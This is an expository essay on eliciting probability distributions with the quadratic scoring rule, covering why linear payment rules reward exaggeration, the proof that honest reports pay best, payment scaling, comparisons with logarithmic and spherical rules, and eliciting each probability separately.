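# Eliciting a whole probability distribution with a quadratic scoring rule, and what it costs to ask for each probability separately

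## What is being asked for, and why the payment formula matters

Belief elicitation means getting a person to put numbers on how likely they think each of several outcomes is. Experimental economists do it to learn why people in their laboratories act as they do. Weather services do it daily, and anyone who asks a doctor or a geologist for the odds is loosely doing the same. Often the person asking attaches money to the answer. The respondent states some probabilities, and once the outcome is known, a formula uses both to set the payment. A respondent who understands the formula can work out which answer pays best, and under some natural formulas that answer is far from what she believes.

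In *A Penny for Your Thoughts*, a survey of elicitation methods, Schlag, Tremewan and van der Weele (2014) give a typical reason for asking people for their probabilities. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the offer is rejected, both get nothing. A generous offer may come from kindness or from fear of rejection, and the offer alone doesn't show which. Knowing how likely the proposer thinks the other player is to reject a low offer helps to distinguish the two motives.

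Suppose candidates A, B and C stand in an election that exactly one of them will win. Each possible winner is a state; in general there are n states, of which exactly one will occur. A respondent thinks A has a 50 per cent chance, B 30 and C 20, so her belief vector p is (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). Healy gives such numbers a concrete meaning in *ExpEcon Methods*, a set of lecture slides. Believing that B will win with probability 0.3 means being indifferent between $10 if B wins and a 30 per cent chance of $10 from a device with known odds, such as a ten-sided die. The questioner wants to know what she believes, even if she is badly wrong about the election.

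The whole distribution over n states consists of n non-negative numbers that sum to one, so any n − 1 of them determine the last. If the respondent assigns 0.5 to A and 0.3 to B, the remaining state, C, must get 0.2. The respondent therefore has to choose one number when there are two states and nineteen when there are twenty.

What the questioner actually receives is a report, written r, and r may differ from p. A scoring rule is a formula S(r, i) that sets the payment when the report is r and state i occurs. Before the election the respondent cannot know which payment she will get, but she can work out the average, weighting each possible payment by her own belief in the state that triggers it:

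expected payment = p₁ S(r, 1) + p₂ S(r, 2) + … + pₙ S(r, n)

The weights in this average are her beliefs p, even if her report r differs from them. A risk-neutral respondent cares only about the average, which is her expected payment. She values a 50 per cent chance of $10 at exactly $5, and she chooses the report that makes her expected payment largest. Real people are often not risk-neutral, but risk neutrality is the right assumption to start with, because a formula that fails under it has little to recommend it.

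The scheme also needs an outcome that the questioner will see whatever the respondent reports. The statistician Leonard J. Savage worried about this in a 1971 paper on elicitation. *個人的確率の抽出に関する1971年のサヴェジ氏の論文の第10節について* (Sono, 2006), a Japanese commentary on the paper's last section, quotes Savage's example of a geologist who gives an opinion on an oil well. If the company will drill regardless, the geologist's fee can depend on what the drill finds. If the company drills only when the geologist is optimistic, a pessimistic report is never tested, and the questioner cannot pay the geologist as the contract specifies. Elections avoid this problem because someone wins whatever the respondent says.

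### Why the obvious formula fails

The first formula most people would think of pays in proportion to the probability that the respondent put on the state that occurred. Take $10 times that probability. If she said 0.3 for B and B wins, she gets $3. More confidence in the right answer earns more, which sounds fair. Here is what several reports would earn the respondent whose beliefs are (0.5, 0.3, 0.2):

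| Report (A, B, C) | Payment if A wins | Payment if B wins | Payment if C wins | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the honest report | $5 | $3 | $2 | $3.80 |
| (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) | $7 | $2 | $1 | $4.30 |
| (1, 0, 0) | $10 | $0 | $0 | $5.00 |
| (0, 1, 0) | $0 | $10 | $0 | $3.00 |

She earns $1.20 less on average by reporting honestly than by claiming to be certain of A. Claiming certainty of A also pays more on average than any other report, including those outside these four rows. Her expected payment is $5 times her report for A, plus $3 times her report for B, plus $2 times her report for C. This is an average of $5, $3 and $2, weighted by her reports, so it cannot exceed $5, and she gets the most by reporting 100% for A. Each percentage point she moves from C to A raises her expected payment by 3 cents, because she gains 5 cents from A and loses 2 from C.

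The questioner then reads (1, 0, 0). A respondent with beliefs (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) would send the same report as one with (0.34, 0.33, 0.33), so the questioner learns only which outcome the respondent thinks most likely, which statisticians call the mode. Healy points out that with two states, the best report under this linear rule jumps from 0 to 100 per cent as the belief crosses 50 per cent. The rule is adequate if the questioner wants only the mode. Schlag and colleagues note that a fixed reward for naming the right outcome elicits the mode, even from people who are not risk neutral. Such a reward cannot elicit the probabilities themselves.

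Bessler and a co-author (1989) tested in a laboratory whether people would exploit the formula. They kept only subjects who valued money linearly over the range of rewards on offer, then had them make probability forecasts under an improper rule, one that does not make honesty the best policy. Over many periods the subjects behaved as the theory predicts, though inexperienced subjects sometimes missed the best strategy in the early periods. A bad formula might therefore do little harm when a newcomer is asked only once, but it would be unwise to rely on this.

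Other formulas distort in other directions, so the same beliefs can lead to different best answers. Norton (2017), in *Circularity in the Scoring Rule Vindication of Probabilities*, recounts an example in which a weather forecaster must give a single number for tomorrow's temperature. If the score counts only exact hits, the best forecast is the most probable temperature. If the score is the average absolute error, the best forecast is the median, the temperature that the forecaster thinks is equally likely to be too high or too low. If the score uses squared errors, the best forecast is the mean.

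A questioner who wants the belief vector itself needs a rule under which the belief vector is the best answer. A scoring rule is proper if, for every possible p, no report has a higher expected payment than r = p. It is strictly proper if, for every possible p, r = p has a higher expected payment than every other report. Strictness is needed because a constant payment is also proper, as Border observes in the lecture notes *Convexity and incentive design*, and a respondent who gets $5 regardless of the report loses nothing by making numbers up. The condition must hold for every possible p because the linear rule, for example, rewards honesty in someone who is certain that A will win, but the questioner can't know in advance that the respondent is such a person.

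Healy, following Savage, explains why a strictly proper rule exists by treating a scoring rule as a menu of bets. For any one candidate, the questioner offers the respondent a choice between $10 if that candidate wins and $10 if that candidate loses. Her choice shows only which side of 50 per cent her belief is on. The questioner then adds a third option, a sure $7.50. Now she bets on the candidate if her belief is above 75 per cent, bets against if it is below 25 per cent, and takes the sure money if it is in between. The respondent with beliefs (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) takes the $7.50 for A, where either bet is worth only $5 to her, and for B, where betting against is worth $7. She bets against C, because that bet is worth $8. The questioner has learned that her beliefs for A and B lie between 25 and 75 per cent and that her belief for C is below 25 per cent.

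Adding more bets at suitable prices narrows the range of beliefs for which each bet is best. In the limit, the menu has one bet for every probability from 0 to 1, and each bet is best only for a person with exactly that belief. Stating a probability then amounts to choosing a bet, and the rule is strictly proper. The linear rule also offers many bets, but the middle ones are only blends of the extreme ones. For example, the report (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) buys half of a $10 bet on A, three tenths of a $10 bet on B and a fifth of a $10 bet on C. A respondent who thinks the bet on A is the best of the three has no reason to mix in the other two. The quadratic scoring rule, which deducts the squared distance between the report and the outcome, has a different best bet for every belief vector, and it works for any number of states.

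### One question or several

The questioner can ask for the three numbers in two ways. In a joint question, the respondent divides 100 percentage points among A, B and C, so her probabilities have to sum to one, and the questioner scores the whole vector at once. With separate questions, she gives each candidate's probability of winning in turn, and the questioner scores each answer on its own, according to whether that candidate won or lost. These answers don't have to sum to one. She could say 0.55, 0.35 and 0.2, which add up to 1.1.

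In theory, asking for the whole distribution at once and asking for each probability separately give the same information. If the scoring rule is strictly proper in each case, a risk-neutral respondent with beliefs (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) reports those probabilities either way, so the choice between the two methods depends on other considerations.

The most tangible cost is money. A questioner usually cannot charge respondents who do badly, so payments cannot be negative, and her budget must cover the payment cap M, the most she could owe. Asking three questions with a prize for each can cost more than asking one, unless she shrinks the prizes, which weakens the incentive. Incentive strength here means the expected amount of money a respondent loses by making a given misreport, at a fixed payment cap. Under the linear rule above, claiming certainty about A raised the respondent's expected payment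 by $1.20. Under a strictly proper rule, every misreport lowers the expected payment, but the loss may be only a few cents, and a respondent may not bother to think hard to avoid it.

Stated probabilities are coherent if they obey the laws of probability, which for states like these means that none is negative and they sum to one. The joint question requires coherent answers. Separate questions don't, so the answers may not form a usable distribution, but they let the questioner see how consistent the respondent's thinking is.

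Attitudes to risk complicate both. In a passage that Sono quotes, Savage wrote that larger possible gains and losses give an expert more reason to think before answering, but also push the expert to report numbers that partly reflect a like or dislike of risk instead of real probabilities. Savage hoped that small or even purely symbolic payments would be enough. Separate questions add a further complication because they give the respondent several bets on the same election, and she can use one to offset possible losses on another.

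The last consideration is effort, which may decide the matter in practice. Savage thought it "by no means easy to elicit your own probabilities", and named vagueness as a major obstacle, since people's first reactions often change a good deal once they reflect on what those reactions imply. Each additional probability takes more of this work. It is not clear in advance whether answering three short questions is harder than answering one that requires keeping three candidates in mind at once.

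### Where the idea came from

The quadratic rule began as a way to grade weather forecasters, who were stating probabilities before there was a sound method of grading them. Border traces the practice to W. E. Cooke in Western Australia in 1905, and quotes an American critic who objected that the public wanted unequivocal forecasts. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, complained that forecasters were "hedging" or "playing the system", since it was often easier to analyse how a forecast would affect the score than to analyse the weather. As a remedy, he proposed a score for any set of mutually exclusive and exhaustive classes whose forecast probabilities sum to one. The score is the sum of the squared differences between each class's stated probability and its outcome, which is 1 if the class occurred and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecast scores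 0, and complete confidence in the wrong class scores 2.

Brier illustrated the score with ten forecasts of rain or no rain, and it rained on three of the ten occasions. The forecasts had an average score of 0.19. A forecaster who couldn't tell one occasion from another would have scored 0.42 by saying 30 per cent every time, and 0.44 by saying 20 per cent. Brier's mathematical claim was that, among forecasters who say the same thing on every occasion, the one whose probabilities match the relative frequencies gets the best score. He added that the score encourages forecasters to state unbiased estimates, and that anyone who puts down only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them is "fooling nobody but himself". He did not prove that reporting a private belief about a single event earns the best expected score. Border notes that people generally credit Brier with the first strictly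 proper rule, but admits to finding the argument hard to follow. Norton reads the paper as a result about frequencies, which seems right. But the same calculation, with the respondent's beliefs in place of the frequencies, shows that she does best by reporting those beliefs.

Others took that step over the next two decades. In the meantime, I. J. Good showed that the logarithm of the probability placed on the state that occurred is also a strictly proper rule, and in 1956 John McCarthy stated, without proof, a general description of all such rules. The Italian probabilist Bruno de Finetti, who held that a probability is always a particular person's degree of belief, took up the squared penalty in the 1960s and 1970s. Norton lists the uses he had in mind: a geologist whose fee depends on the score, wagers on sporting events, and multiple-choice exams in which students spread probabilities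 over the answers. Williamson (2009), in *Review of Bruno de Finetti's 'Philosophical Lectures on Probability'*, describes how de Finetti had earlier founded his whole account of probability on betting, with coherent beliefs as those that no opponent could exploit for a sure gain. By his lectures of 1979, he had replaced that argument with scoring rules, using Brier's score as the standard choice.

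Savage's paper, *Elicitation of Personal Probabilities and Expectations*, appeared in December 1971, a month after his death. According to Sono, it drew on at least ten years of discussion with de Finetti. Savage names Brier as the earliest known reference on proper scoring rules and works out what all such rules have in common. For a single event, the expected payment from an honest report traces a curve as the respondent's belief varies. As Schlag and colleagues give Savage's condition, the rule is strictly proper if and only if this curve is strictly convex, meaning that it bends upwards throughout, and the straight line showing any fixed report's expected payment at each belief touches the curve where belief and report agree. Those lines are the bets on the menu. Many curves meet the condition, so there are many strictly proper rules. One of them is Brier's squared errors, with the sign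 reversed so that a higher score is better.

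## Writing the quadratic rule and checking that honesty pays best

Let D(r, i) be the squared distance between report and outcome, as in Brier's score. If B wins, the outcome is (0, 1, 0), and for the honest report (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) the squared distance is 0.5² + 0.7² + 0.2² = 0.78. If A wins it is 0.38, and if C wins it is 0.98. The quadratic score is 1 minus this distance:

S(r, i) = 1 − D(r, i)

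A second form is quicker to compute. The state that occurred contributes (1 − rᵢ)² to the distance, which is 1 − 2rᵢ + rᵢ², and every other state contributes the square of its own report. Adding these up and subtracting from 1 leaves

S(r, i) = 2rᵢ − (r₁² + r₂² + … + rₙ²)

The two forms always give the same number. Many authors use D itself, as Brier did, so a lower score is better. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) note in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* that most recent work follows this convention, so it helps to check the sign before comparing papers.

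The second form also shows how the quadratic rule fixes the linear rule. The term 2rᵢ is a linear reward for the probability placed on the winner. The online chapter *Scoring Rules* describes the remaining term as a "quadratic punishment" that discourages the forecaster from pushing a prediction to 0 or 1. This deduction is the same whoever wins. It is largest, at 1, when the report puts all the probability on one candidate, and smallest when it gives every candidate the same probability.

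Schlag and colleagues describe a purchase that has the same effect. A ticket on A is worth $1 if A wins. Its price starts at zero and rises continuously, and the respondent buys two hundredths of a ticket for each cent the price rises, until she chooses to stop. If she stops at price r, she holds 2r tickets and has spent r² dollars. If she gives A a 50 per cent chance, a ticket is worth 50 cents to her, so she gains by buying at 49 cents, loses by buying at 51, and should stop at exactly 50. Schlag and colleagues present this for a single event, but it works just as well when repeated for each candidate. If candidate i wins, her tickets pay 2rᵢ dollars and she has spent the sum of her squared reports, so her net gain in dollars is the quadratic score.

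### The proof

The expected score is the average of S(r, 1), …, S(r, n), weighted by the respondent's beliefs. The deduction does not depend on which state occurs, and the beliefs sum to one, so the deduction passes through the average unchanged:

expected score = 2(p₁r₁ + … + pₙrₙ) − (r₁² + … + rₙ²)

Each state now has a term of its own, 2pᵢrᵢ − rᵢ². Since (pᵢ − rᵢ)² = pᵢ² − 2pᵢrᵢ + rᵢ², that term equals pᵢ² − (pᵢ − rᵢ)². Adding up over the states gives

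expected score = (p₁² + … + pₙ²) − [(p₁ − r₁)² + … + (pₙ − rₙ)²]

The sum of the respondent's squared beliefs is fixed, so her report affects her expected score only through its squared distance from her beliefs. That squared distance is zero when every rᵢ equals pᵢ and positive otherwise. The honest report therefore has a higher expected score than any other, and a misreport lowers the expected score by exactly its squared distance from her beliefs.

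The argument uses the fact that the beliefs sum to one to take the deduction out of the average, but it doesn't require the reports to sum to one. Each state's term is largest at rᵢ = pᵢ, whatever the respondent says about the other states. She would therefore still do best to report her beliefs if the questioner let her name any n numbers. If her numbers do not sum to one, some coherent report would have earned her more whichever state occurred. *LLM eBay* (2026), a proposal for a marketplace in fine-tuned language models, uses the same proof for sellers who report a list of numbers that a verifier later measures. Those numbers need not be probabilities of exclusive states. The proof requires only that the measurements be right on average, since a biased verifier would give honest sellers a reason to shift their reports towards the biased figure.

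One part of the expected score depends only on what the respondent believes, and the other depends on how far her report strays from those beliefs. Bickel (2010), in *Scoring Rules and Decision Analysis Education*, labels these parts "care" and "honesty", and notes that the expected score of every strictly proper rule splits this way. Under the quadratic rule, care is the sum of the respondent's squared beliefs. It ranges from 1/n, when she thinks all n states are equally likely, to 1, when she is certain. An honest respondent can raise her expected score only by learning more.

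### From a score to a payment

The quadratic score runs from −1, for a respondent who was certain of a state that did not occur, to 1. The questioner can turn it into money without ever charging her by multiplying it by a positive constant and adding another constant. This does not change how she ranks her possible reports. Adding a bonus that depends only on the outcome, such as an extra dollar if C wins, would not change her ranking either.

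For payments between 0 and the cap M, the formula is

payment = M × (1 − D(r, i)/2)

The rule halves the squared distance D because D can be as large as 2. When the reports lie between 0 and 1 and sum to one, their squares sum to at most 1, so D = 1 − 2rᵢ + (r₁² + … + rₙ²) cannot exceed 2 − 2rᵢ. It reaches 2 when the respondent puts probability 1 on a single wrong state. This limit does depend on the reports summing to one. A respondent free to report (0, 1, 1) would be at a squared distance of 3 if A won, and would owe the questioner half of M. In money, the expected loss from a misreport is M/2 times its squared distance from the belief vector.

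It is easy to put the wrong factor in place of the half. On a slide headed "More Than One Event", Healy multiplies the squared distance by m/(m − 1), where m is the number of states, and labels the result as scaled to lie between 0 and 1. With three candidates the factor is 3/2, three times the correct value. At M = $10, the honest respondent with beliefs (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) would receive $4.30 if A won but would owe $1.70 if B won and $4.70 if C won. Someone certain of the wrong candidate would owe $20. The slide also gives a more general version, in which the factor can be as high as (m − 1)/m when the top payment is 1. That limit is correct for two states but too high for three or more.

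The rule on the slide is still strictly proper, but if the questioner rounds the negative payments up to zero, respondents again have the incentive to exaggerate that the quadratic rule was supposed to remove. The honest respondent then earns $4.30 half the time and nothing otherwise, for an average of $2.15, while one who claims to be certain of A averages $5.00.

The factor m/(m − 1) is appropriate when a perfect answer should get the top score and a report of equal probabilities should get zero. Bickel (2007) derives it from these two conditions in *Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules*. They suit an exam, where a student with no idea should get no marks and a confidently wrong student can get a negative mark.

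### What a lie costs

With M = $10, the respondent with beliefs (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) faces these payments:

| Report (A, B, C) | If A wins | If B wins | If C wins | Expected payment | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the honest report | $8.10 | $6.10 | $5.10 | $6.90 | – |
| (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) | $9.30 | $4.30 | $3.30 | $6.60 | $0.30 |
| (1, 0, 0) | $10.00 | $0 | $0 | $5.00 | $1.90 |
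| (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) | $6.67 | $6.67 | $6.67 | $6.67 | $0.23 |

The loss formula reproduces the last column. For example, the report (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) differs from her beliefs by 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. The squares of these differences sum to 0.06, and multiplying by half of $10 gives a loss of 30 cents. Claiming to be certain of A, which gained her $1.20 under the linear rule, costs her $1.90 under the quadratic rule.

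Smaller lies cost very little. Moving ten percentage points from C to A lowers her expected payment by 10 cents, and moving one point lowers it by a tenth of a cent, because the loss grows with the square of the error. The row of equal thirds is more worrying. A respondent who does no thinking can write down ⅓ three times and collect a sure $6.67, only 3 per cent less than honesty earns on average. The certainty makes this answer even more tempting to anyone who dislikes gambling. The problem gets worse as the number of states grows. Other smooth proper rules share the weakness, because the expected payment is flat near the best report.

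The payments give the respondent a stronger incentive to learn than to report her beliefs exactly. If she could find out the winner before answering, her expected payment would rise from $6.90 to $10, a gain of $3.10. A questioner can therefore put some trust in the quadratic rule to get respondents to read the polls, but must rely mostly on their goodwill to tell a belief of 30 per cent from one of 33.

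### Why the rule works: convex functions and their tangents

Completing the square makes the proof short, but it makes the result look like an algebraic coincidence. The result follows from a general fact about proper rules, which appeared in the previous section for a single event and holds for any number of states.

Let G(p) be the expected score of an honest respondent with beliefs p. The expected score of any fixed report, plotted against the belief, is a straight line when there are two states and a plane when there are three. Under a proper rule, no report has a higher expected score than the honest one, so G(p) is the height of the highest of these lines or planes at p. This makes G convex, like a bowl. *Proper Calibeating* (2026) proves this in one line for scores written as penalties, where the lowest of many linear functions is concave.

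The argument also runs backwards, which gives a recipe for building rules. Take any strictly convex function G. For each report r, find the plane that touches G at r, and pay in state i the height of that plane at the point where state i is certain. Since G bends upwards, the plane lies below it everywhere except at r. A respondent with beliefs p therefore expects G(p) from the honest report and less from any other. Frongillo (2022), in *Quantum Information Elicitation*, which extends scoring rules to beliefs about quantum systems, states the ordinary version as a formula:

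S(r, i) = G(r) + (slopes of G at r) · (eᵢ − r)

Here eᵢ is the outcome written as a list with a 1 in position i and 0s elsewhere, and the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products. To get the quadratic rule, let G be the sum of squares. Its slopes at r are 2r₁, …, 2rₙ, so the formula gives the sum of squared reports, plus 2rᵢ, minus twice the sum of squared reports, which simplifies to 2rᵢ minus the sum of squared reports, as before. The expected loss from a misreport is the gap at p between the graph of G and the plane that touches it at r. For the sum of squares, this gap is the squared distance between p and r.

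This is the general description that McCarthy gave in 1956, for finitely many states. Waghmare and Ziegel credit Gneiting and Raftery with the fully general version in 2007. A table in *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (2026) sets out the convex functions and losses behind the three best-known rules. In the notation used here, with ‖r‖ for the square root of the sum of squared reports, and leaving out a constant, they are:

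| Rule | Score if state i occurs | G(p), the honest expected score | Expected loss from reporting r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | 2rᵢ − ‖r‖² | ‖p‖² | sum of (pⱼ − rⱼ)² |
| Logarithmic | ln rᵢ | sum of pⱼ ln pⱼ | sum of pⱼ ln(pⱼ/rⱼ) |
| Spherical | rᵢ/‖r‖ | ‖p‖ | ‖p‖ − (p · r)/‖r‖ |

### What sets the quadratic rule apart

Any strictly convex function yields a strictly proper rule, so properness alone is no reason to choose the quadratic rule over the others. In 1998 the economist Reinhard Selten gave four axioms that, according to Healy, only the quadratic rule and its rescaled versions satisfy.

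Symmetry requires that the score not depend on the names of the states. If two candidates swap names, and the report and the result swap with them, the score stays the same.

Elongation invariance requires that adding a state that cannot happen leaves the payment unchanged. Suppose the questioner adds a fourth candidate and the respondent gives that candidate no chance. Her report becomes (0.5, 0.3, 0.2, 0), the extra term in the squared distance is zero, and she still earns $8.10, $6.10 or $5.10, depending on who wins. The factor m/(m − 1) breaks this axiom because it drops from 3/2 to 4/3 when the fourth candidate is added, which raises her payment for a win by A from $4.30 to $4.93.

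Neutrality requires the expected loss from believing p and reporting q to equal the expected loss from believing q and reporting p. Healy's slide states this for expected scores, which cannot be right, since the quadratic rule itself fails that condition. Bickel's 2007 paper states it for losses. Suppose there are two states, and one person believes 50–50 but reports 99–1, while another believes 99–1 but reports 50–50. The expected quadratic loss is 0.48 for both. Under the logarithmic rule, the person who exaggerates has an expected loss of 1.61, and the overcautious one 0.64.

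The last axiom is properness itself.

Neutrality is the axiom that excludes the logarithmic and spherical rules, which satisfy the other three. It is also the easiest to dispute. If the questioner cannot tell which of two people has the right beliefs, there is some reason to use a rule that treats their errors alike. But a hospital might well consider false certainty worse than excessive caution, and would then not want a neutral rule. Bickel describes a similar dispute over effectiveness, the property that a report closer to the truth always has a higher expected score than one further away. Friedman proved that the quadratic and spherical rules have this property for suitable measures of distance, and Nau replied that it is difficult to justify as a requirement.

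A more practical argument is that people round their answers. Suppose the questioner accepts only multiples of 10 per cent. Healy notes that the rescaled quadratic rules are the only proper rules under which the best permitted answer is always the one nearest to the belief. Someone who believes 34 per cent does best to say 30, and someone who believes 36 per cent does best to say 40. Under any other proper rule, the switch between neighbouring answers is sometimes not at the midpoint, so the questioner would have to know the rule's shape to interpret the answers correctly.

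For a questioner with a fixed budget, the strongest argument for the quadratic rule is about incentives, and it applies when there are two states. Healy's proof starts with payments between 0 and M. Each report corresponds to a straight line that runs from the payment if the event fails, at p = 0, to the payment if it happens, at p = 1. Both ends lie between 0 and M, so the line's slope lies between −M and M. These lines are the tangents of G, so the slope of G can rise by at most 2M as the belief goes from 0 to 1. The curvature of G is the rate at which its slope rises, and misreporting a belief by a small amount e lowers the expected payment by about half the curvature there times e². The total curvature over all beliefs is at most 2M, and the quadratic rule spreads it evenly. Any other rule with the same payment cap must have less curvature at some beliefs, so its weakest incentive is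 weaker.

Schlag and colleagues prove a similar result in a different way. They show that, for any other proper rule with payments in the same range, there is some belief near which the quadratic rule gives a stronger incentive to tell the truth. Other rules can still do better at particular beliefs. If a questioner already knows that respondents' beliefs will be close to 50 per cent, for example, a rule with its curvature concentrated there would work better. *Optimization of Scoring Rules* (2020) considers a questioner who wants to elicit an average between 0 and 1, such as the probability of an event, and must choose a rule without knowing which beliefs to expect. It finds that the quadratic rule's worst-case performance is close to the best that any such rule can achieve.

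### The logarithmic and spherical rules

*Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) compares the three rules by their curvature. The quadratic penalises errors evenly across all probabilities, the logarithmic most harshly near 0 and 1, and the spherical most in the middle. With two states, the spherical score already runs from 0 to 1, so it is easy to compare with the quadratic. With a $10 cap, misstating a 50 per cent belief by five points costs about 3.5 cents under the spherical rule and 2.5 cents under the quadratic. For a belief near 0 or 100 per cent, the same error costs little more than 1 cent under the spherical rule and 2.5 cents under the quadratic.

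Under the logarithmic rule, a respondent who gives no chance to the state that occurs scores minus infinity, and no scaling will fit that between 0 and M. The usual remedy is to put a floor under the probabilities. *AlphaBet* (2026), which trains language models to forecast events, considers a logarithmic reward that treats any probability below 0.001 as 0.001, and shows that this rule is no longer proper. Someone who gives an event one chance in 2,000 gets the same score if it occurs whether she reports that or zero, so she may as well report zero and put the difference on the other state. *AlphaBet* also points out that the quadratic reward needs no floor. The distortion from a floor of 0.001 is tiny, but a low floor widens the range of scores that must fit between 0 and M, which weakens the incentive everywhere else. Even with a floor of 1 per cent and a $10 cap, misstating a 50 per cent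 belief by five points costs only 1.1 cents on average.

Selten also objected that the logarithmic rule is extremely sensitive to small mistakes about small probabilities. A respondent who believes that an event has one chance in a thousand and writes 0 has made a trivial error by most standards. Her expected loss is a thousandth of a cent under the quadratic rule with a $10 cap, but infinite under the logarithmic rule. Once she has written 0, the logarithmic rule is also insensitive to how wrong she is, because her expected loss would still be infinite if she thought the event 90 per cent likely.

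Bickel's 2010 paper accepts these facts and defends the rule anyway. In his university course on decision analysis, students spread probabilities over the four answers to each exam question and receive a logarithmic score. They learn on the first day that a score of minus infinity means dropping the course or failing it. Bickel argues that nobody has to write a zero, and that a student who does should ask whether she has ever been sure of something and been wrong. In Bayesian reasoning, no amount of evidence can revise a probability of zero, so a careful person would not assign one to anything possible. Nervous students can use a "safe harbor statement" to have every zero replaced by a small number of their own choosing. This is a good answer for a teacher who wants to instil humility, but it is less help to an experimenter with a budget, who cannot fine anyone an infinite amount and has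 to put a floor on the score.

Bickel's more important argument is that the logarithmic score depends only on the probability assigned to what happened. With more than two states, it is the only proper rule with this property, called locality. The quadratic score also depends on how the respondent divides the remaining probability among the other states, which can look unfair. If A wins, a respondent who reported (0.52, 0.48, 0) receives $7.70, while one who reported (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) receives $8.13 despite giving A a lower probability.

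Bickel's data from five years of Stanford midterms suggest how often this would happen. Had the exams used quadratic scoring, about 6 per cent of students on a typical question, and over 28 per cent on one question, would have scored below someone who had put less probability on the right answer. The two rules would still have ranked students almost identically on total exam scores, with a rank correlation of 0.991. An instructor handing back papers has to worry about the reversals on individual questions. They don't matter to a questioner who pays for beliefs, because the questioner isn't ranking anyone and a respondent's best answer doesn't depend on what other people earn.

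Locality also means that splitting a question into stages does not change the total logarithmic score. The questioner could first ask how likely A is to win and then, if A loses, how likely B is to beat C. The respondent would say 0.5 and then 0.6. If B wins, her logarithmic scores for the two stages add up to the score she would have received for saying 0.3 at the start, because 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. *Entropy-Regularized Inference* (2025) uses the same beliefs to show that quadratic scores do not add up in this way. Her squared distances in the two stages are 0.50 and 0.32, or 0.82 in total, compared with 0.78 for the single question. She has reason to be honest under either arrangement, but with the quadratic rule the number of stages affects what she earns.

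*From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021) treats the choice between rules as a value judgement, which seems right. If the difference between a 1 per cent and a 0.1 per cent chance of disaster matters a great deal, the logarithmic rule rewards forecasters for attending to it, while the quadratic rule gives them little reason to. According to Waghmare and Ziegel, Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score, a quadratic rule, and Metaculus uses the logarithmic rule. The case for the quadratic rule is stronger when people are paid from a fixed budget, because its payments are bounded without imposing a floor and its incentive for honesty is equally strong whatever they believe.

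The quadratic rule is also the only one of the three that can score a list of probabilities without requiring them to sum to one. Without that requirement, a respondent under the logarithmic rule would give every candidate 100 per cent and get the top score whoever won. The spherical rule depends only on the ratios between the answers, so (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and (1, 0.6, 0.4) get the same score. Under the quadratic rule, a respondent who believes the probabilities are (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) still expects the highest score from reporting exactly those numbers.

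## Asking for each probability separately, and the price in money

The quadratic score is a sum with one term for each state, so the questioner can take it apart and score each answer on its own. In the election between A, B and C, she first asks how likely A is to win. If the respondent answers x, the score is

1 − (outcome − x)²

where the outcome is 1 if A wins and 0 if A loses. She then does the same for B and for C. The formula is the joint rule, scaled to run from 0 to 1, for a question with only two states, "A wins" and "A loses". With two states the same error appears twice in the squared distance, and the halving cancels this. Honesty is still the best policy: a respondent who believes p and answers x lowers her expected score by (p − x)².

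The questioner can turn these scores into money under a $10 cap in two ways. She can pay for all three answers, each worth up to a third of $10. Or she can wait until the respondent has answered, draw one of the three questions at random, and pay up to $10 for that answer alone. Suppose the respondent honestly reports (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and B wins. The answer about A earns $7.50 if the questioner draws it, the answer about B $5.10, and the answer about C $9.60. The average is $7.40, which is also what the respondent gets if the questioner pays a third of each. The two methods are therefore equivalent for a risk-neutral respondent, but not for one who dislikes risk or wants to hedge.

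In *PJ's Elicitation Toolbox*, a web page of ready-made screens for experiments, Healy recommends eliciting a whole distribution over a number, such as someone's test score, by splitting the possible scores into bins, asking for the probability of each bin, and paying for one bin picked at random. For details, the page refers readers to Healy and Leo's handbook chapter *Belief Elicitation* (2024), which reviews the incentive-compatible ways of eliciting many features of a person's beliefs. For the individual bins, the page uses a mechanism that compares the respondent's answer with a random number, rather than the quadratic score.

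### Comparing the answer with a random number

The economist Edi Karni set out this mechanism formally in 2009. For candidate A it works as follows:

1. The respondent states x, her probability that A will win.
2. The questioner draws a number q between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely.
3. If q is no greater than x, the respondent gets a bet that pays a fixed prize if A wins.
4. If q is greater than x, she gets a lottery ticket that pays the same prize with probability q.

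An honest answer always gets her whichever she thinks is better, the bet on A or the lottery ticket. Suppose she believes that A has a 50 per cent chance but says 30. If q turns out to be 0.4, she gets a lottery ticket with a 40 per cent chance of winning instead of a bet that she thinks has a 50 per cent chance. If she says 70 and q is 0.6, she keeps the bet and misses a lottery ticket with a 60 per cent chance. When q falls outside the gap between her answer and her belief, she gets the same thing as if she had answered honestly, so lying can never help her.

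The same reasoning gives the size of the loss. If her answer is 20 percentage points off, q falls in the gap 20 per cent of the time, and when it does, her chance of the prize is on average 10 points lower than it could have been. The lie therefore lowers her overall chance of winning by 2 percentage points. In general the loss is (p − x)²/2, which is half the loss from the same error under the quadratic score with the same maximum payment.

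Healy's lecture slides show where the half comes from. Averaged over all values of q, the respondent's chance of winning the prize is

½ × [1 − (outcome − x)²] + ½ × outcome

The first part is half a quadratic score. The second is a bonus that she gets if A wins, whatever she said, so half of the money at stake gives her no incentive to be honest.

Karni's mechanism never lets the respondent bet against A. Under the quadratic score, an answer of 0 pays the full prize if A loses and nothing if A wins. Under Karni's mechanism, the same answer always gets her a lottery ticket with, on average, a 50 per cent chance of the prize, whatever happens to A. The slope of her expected payment, plotted against her belief, therefore runs from 0 to the size of the prize, whereas under the quadratic score it runs from minus the prize to plus the prize. Since the incentive comes from the change in slope,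 Karni's mechanism has half as much incentive to spread over the possible beliefs.

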